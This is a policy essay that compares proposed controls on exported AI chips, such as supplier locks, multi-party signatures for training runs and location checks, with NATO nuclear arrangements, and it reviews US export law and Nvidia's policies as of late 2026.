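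A double veto like Thor's would require two signatures before the chips ran a large job, one from the supplier's government and one from the host's. The host already has a cruder veto, because it can cut off the electricity or send police into the data centre. Withholding a signature would let it stop one job and leave the rest running. But like the British key, the host's signature would have no effect on the far larger number of chips the supplier kept at home.

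The counterpart of the MLF is a data centre that several states own and staff together. Sastry and colleagues list a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments could direct computing power. Each member's power would depend on the voting rule, and the governments planning the MLF never agreed on one. Unlike a co-owner of a missile fleet, a member could copy the trained model and leave with everything the project had produced, unless the others had made sure that the model ran only on the facility's chips.

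A country can avoid foreign locks on its AI chips by importing unlocked chips or making its own. A country that imports them is in much the same position as Britain, which bought Polaris missiles without an American key. The supplier can refuse replacements, repairs and software updates, but the chips keep running, so the pressure takes months or years to work. A country that makes its own chips, as France made its own bombs, avoids this pressure too, but very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips.

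| Form of control | Nuclear precedent | Could the supplier stop the host? | Could the host stop the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's lock | PAL | Yes, once current licences run out | No |
| Double veto | Thor | Yes, on the shared chips | Yes, but only on the shared chips |
| Pooled data centre | MLF | Depends on the voting rule | Depends on the voting rule, and only inside the facility |
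| Unlocked imports | Polaris | Slowly, by refusing replacements and updates | No |
| Domestic chips | French force | Only by blocking the machines that make chips | No |

None of these arrangements would help a government that feared a training run in the United States. To stop one, that government would need a veto that also covered chips there.

### Several signatures for one training run

The proposal by Sastry and colleagues for multiparty control could in principle cover chips in every participating country, including the supplier's. A working scheme would have to go roughly like this:

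1. The developer tells the signers what it plans to train, on which chips, and with how much computation.
2. Each signer examines the plan and either signs an approval for that run or refuses.
3. The chips check the signatures before they will work together as one large cluster.
4. If the run outgrows the approved amount of computation, the chips stop until the developer has a new approval.

The third step needs a chip lock that nobody has built yet, and a developer with enough unlocked chips could ignore the whole procedure.

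Requiring unanimity can block many harmless requests even when each signer refuses only a few. If each of five signers independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, all five will approve only 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the other 23% will be blocked. The blocked share would fall to 5% if all five refused the same requests, and rise to 25% if no two refused the same one.

A scheme could also accept a run with one or two signatures missing. To compare the rules, suppose each signer recognizes and refuses 60% of dangerous requests, again independently.

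| Signatures required | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One signer, acting alone | 5% | 60% |
| All five | 23% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 2.3% | 91% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 68% |

Requiring four signatures instead of five would prevent nine-tenths of the wrongful refusals but let through more than eight times as many dangerous runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous run could do. The signers would probably all read the same safety report from the same developer and share some of its mistakes, so five signatures would give less protection than the table indicates.

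States may also insist on unanimity because, if four signatures are enough, four governments can approve a run over the objection of the government it most threatens. West Germany would have faced the same risk in the MLF under majority voting.

But requiring all five signers to approve a run gives more leverage to any signer that wants something in return, perhaps a share in the model or a trade concession. If four approvals were enough, the developer could proceed without that signer. A signer can also hold up a run by answering late. If each signer independently has a 90% chance of answering within a month, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. The scheme could treat silence as approval after a deadline, but then anyone could obtain a signer's approval by cutting off its communications.

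Sastry and colleagues warn about this concentration of power and disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable. They suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, requiring advance permission only where the risks justify it, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies, and adding legal safeguards. For a panel of signers, the safeguards might include written reasons, a short list of permitted grounds for refusal, and a right of appeal. An appeal body that could overrule the signers would have final control, and governments would argue about its membership instead of the panel's.

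### What American law asked of exported chips in late 2026

American rules in late 2026 dealt with where chips went and who used them, and none required several parties to sign off on a training run. Smuggling was the main reason for these rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

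Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address this. In November 2026, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed in early December to include it in the final bill. The act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the bill's final text.

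The most detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Republican congressman offered for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The definition includes timing a chip's replies to a computer at a known location. It also includes regular inspections of the data centre and signed statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, so the mechanism need not be in the chip.

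The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that an earlier House version would require ten more employees at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people can write regulations and process applications but could hardly review every large training run on American chips.

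Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", a limit on where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware for a location check, but it does not forbid the department from doing so. The department would have two years to study improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, and up to two more years to require those it thought appropriate. If Congress passed this version in December 2026, stronger mechanisms could become compulsory as late as the end of 2030.

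The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to a passage in the Senate bill that told two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It argued that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, which could endanger lives if the chips ran hospital equipment. This objection goes further than the passage, which calls only for a study, but a study is usually the first step towards a requirement.

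Congress was therefore about to require much less than a PAL. A location check plays roughly the same role as the American custodians at allied air bases around 1960, who kept track of the weapons but could not have stopped the host country from taking them.

A separate BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule closes a gap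 that Chinese companies had used to rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

### Nvidia, the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue and has to satisfy both Washington and its foreign customers. In 2025 the US government lifted its restrictions on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. The agency claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documents on the alleged backdoor and that Nvidia denied one existed.

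China may have had other motives, such as steering its companies towards Chinese chips. But the suspicion was plausible, because members of Congress had just proposed location checks on exported chips and American researchers had published designs for off-switches. Pakistan had worried about American nuclear locks for similar reasons.

NVIDIA's chief security officer argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should not have built-in kill switches or backdoors, because these would give hackers a single point to attack and damage trust in American technology. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device that left the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made people less confident in the security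 of their systems.

The argument is strongest against a supplier's lock with one signing key, because that key would be a single point of failure. It is weaker against a lock that the seller discloses in the contract, because much of the post attacks secret backdoors. The post also lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles as products that contain Nvidia processors. A law could exempt most of these, as Huizenga's text does by covering only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres.

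Nvidia contrasted hardware switches with optional software that the user controls. In December 2025 it introduced such a product, later called Fleet Intelligence, which tracks where a customer's chips are. Nvidia described the software as "opt-in", and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported that it had no kill switch. The software estimates a chip's location from data the server sends and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

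On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. BIS will be able to use the results in its audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person but has not said what happens to a customer that fails to comply. For these customers, Nvidia has given up the principle that tracking should be optional, but it has not announced any way to switch a chip off.

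Exports of the more powerful H200 relied on conditions outside the chip. In January 2026, BIS replaced its usual refusal of licences for China with a review of each application. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

- American customers must have enough of the chips, and sales to China must not delay their orders.
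- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. This reassures Washington, but it does not show a Chinese buyer whether the chips contain a hidden switch. Once the chips have arrived, BIS depends on the buyer's screening, because the hardware does not enforce the licence conditions.

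Eastland reports that by early December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would bar sales of the next generation of chips, Blackwell, to China for at least 18 months.

### Terms for partner countries

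The original US House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) offered partners an incentive to accept security mechanisms, which it said might allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. Under Huizenga's later text, the Commerce Department would only have to report any recommendations for such flexibility, so a partner that accepted the mechanisms could not count on easier licences.

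The November rule made access harder for several partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the user is an American company or belongs to one. BIS cited the risk that the chips would be diverted. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in transactions that involve only entities pre-approved by the US government, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). At the same time, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

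Whether a company needs a licence therefore depends more on who owns it than on the technology in its chips. An American company can bring chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company needs a licence even if its chips report their location every hour. NATO has a similar division in Italy, between the American squadrons at Aviano and the Italian ones at Ghedi.

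Partners that tolerate evasion may also face penalties. The Commerce Department could restrict imports or put companies on a trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA. Norway and Denmark, by contrast, kept American protection after refusing to host nuclear weapons.

### Would the terms that worked in NATO work for chips?

Kennedy ordered locks on American weapons in Europe as well as on weapons for allied forces. By contrast, Huizenga's text exempts every chip in the United States and lets the department impose different mechanisms on different regions and companies. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds. Foreign buyers can see that they are accepting a check their American competitors don't have to.

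It is uncertain how much foreign buyers would care whether chips in the United States were locked too. American forces also had the nuclear locks, but this is not known to have persuaded any NATO host to accept them. However, NATO hosts did not compete commercially with the US Air Force, whereas a cloud company in Singapore competes with American ones for the same customers and could lose business if it were treated differently. Manufacturers might find it simpler to put the same mechanism in every chip than to make two versions, but activating it in the United States would be harder than installing it.

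A say in planning helped to satisfy West Germany, and NATO gave it even to allies that hosted no weapons. Huizenga's text requires the Commerce Department to consult other American departments, industry and the public, but not foreign governments. Anyone may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, though a comment period is a poor substitute for a standing committee. The third bill in the package, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China. If the allies did not agree, the United States would impose its controls on their companies.

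An AI-chip counterpart to the Nuclear Planning Group could discuss which uses to prohibit, how large a training run must be to need approval, and when the supplier may suspend licences. Partners could help write those rules without holding a signing key, just as NATO's defence ministers discussed targets without holding a code. As in NATO, consultation would do little to stop a supplier that had already decided what to do.

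Supply would probably matter more to most buyers. A company building a data centre over several years worries, much as Strauss did about the warheads, that the supplier might take the chips away. Recent American policy does little to ease that worry. The government published a worldwide system but never enforced it, allowed licensed H200 sales to China that stopped within the year, and then imposed new licence requirements on partners at three days' notice. The January rule puts American customers first, and IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia supports "first and best access" for American and allied customers.

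A supplier's lock would increase this dependence. Today a buyer that loses its licence loses future deliveries, but with a lock it could also lose the use of chips it has already paid for. To get buyers to accept this risk, the supplier might have to promise deliveries for several years, limit the grounds for withholding a licence, and pay compensation for wrongful shutdowns. The United States would find it hard to keep a multi-year promise because a new Congress or president can change the rules.

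The French case suggests that buyers with good alternatives will refuse locked chips. Huizenga's text addresses this risk by requiring the department to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. The department may waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers have not dealt with the problem of unregulated foreign chips. Supporters of the Match Act hope to limit the alternatives by making it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips.

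These two approaches conflict over time. Restricting alternatives makes buyers more willing to accept a lock now, but it also gives them a reason to develop alternatives that Washington cannot restrict, much as the American law of 1958 did for France. A lock that buyers dislike is therefore easiest to introduce while the supplier has a wide lead, but the lock may help shrink that lead.

### Objections to the comparison

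The first difficulty is that buyers own their chips, whereas the warheads stayed American property. A lock would take away part of what the buyer had paid for, which Nvidia aptly compares to a car dealer keeping control of the parking brake.

Defenders of locks can reply that a sale has never freed a controlled product from American export law, which also covers later transfers between foreign companies. The November rule goes further, because a foreign data centre that already has its chips may need American permission to start using them to provide restricted computing power. In some cases, the exporter must warn it of this. But the legal basis for the rule is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give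 it this authority, which suggests it doubted that it already had the authority.

Suppliers could avoid the problem by keeping the chips and renting out computing power, as American cloud companies already do. This would be close to custody, since an American owner on allied soil could refuse a customer without needing a lock in the hardware. The host would have less control than if it bought the chips, so countries that want their own computing power would probably resist.

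A deeper objection is that rivals have no alliance to sustain the bargain. The United States has not promised to protect China, and China's suspicion of the H20 shows that it would probably distrust an American lock too. Better technology would not remove this distrust, because Beijing would object to an American key even if the lock worked perfectly.

The best answer is to concede that a supplier's lock is unsuitable between rivals and propose reciprocal control instead. If each side could veto the largest training runs on both sides' chips, the two would depend equally on each other's goodwill. Each would also need a way to check the other's hardware. This scheme lacks the incentives that made NATO's work, so it would need another, such as a shared fear of what an uncontrolled training run could do. Commercial demand is a weaker incentive. Chinese customers kept buying less advanced Nvidia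 chips after the H20 dispute, but those chips had no American lock.

Some critics reject nonproliferation as the frame for AI. Few people would benefit if more states had nuclear weapons, but people use AI chips for medical research, weather forecasting and office work, so withholding the chips deprives people of benefits even when it prevents harm. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's American trade body, also warns in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that compulsory, unproven mechanisms could undermine trust in American chips. If buyers then turned to other suppliers, the United States would lose sales and influence over how people use the chips.

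Supporters can answer that a technology can be controlled without being kept scarce. PALs did not reduce the number of weapons in Europe, and a rule on the largest training runs would affect very few users.

This reply works for a narrow rule but not for every rule that governments have adopted. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The November threshold therefore covers data centres much too small to train the most advanced models in a reasonable time. It came with an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. But a data centre can honestly claim that exemption only if it knows what its customers run, and many customers would rather not tell it.
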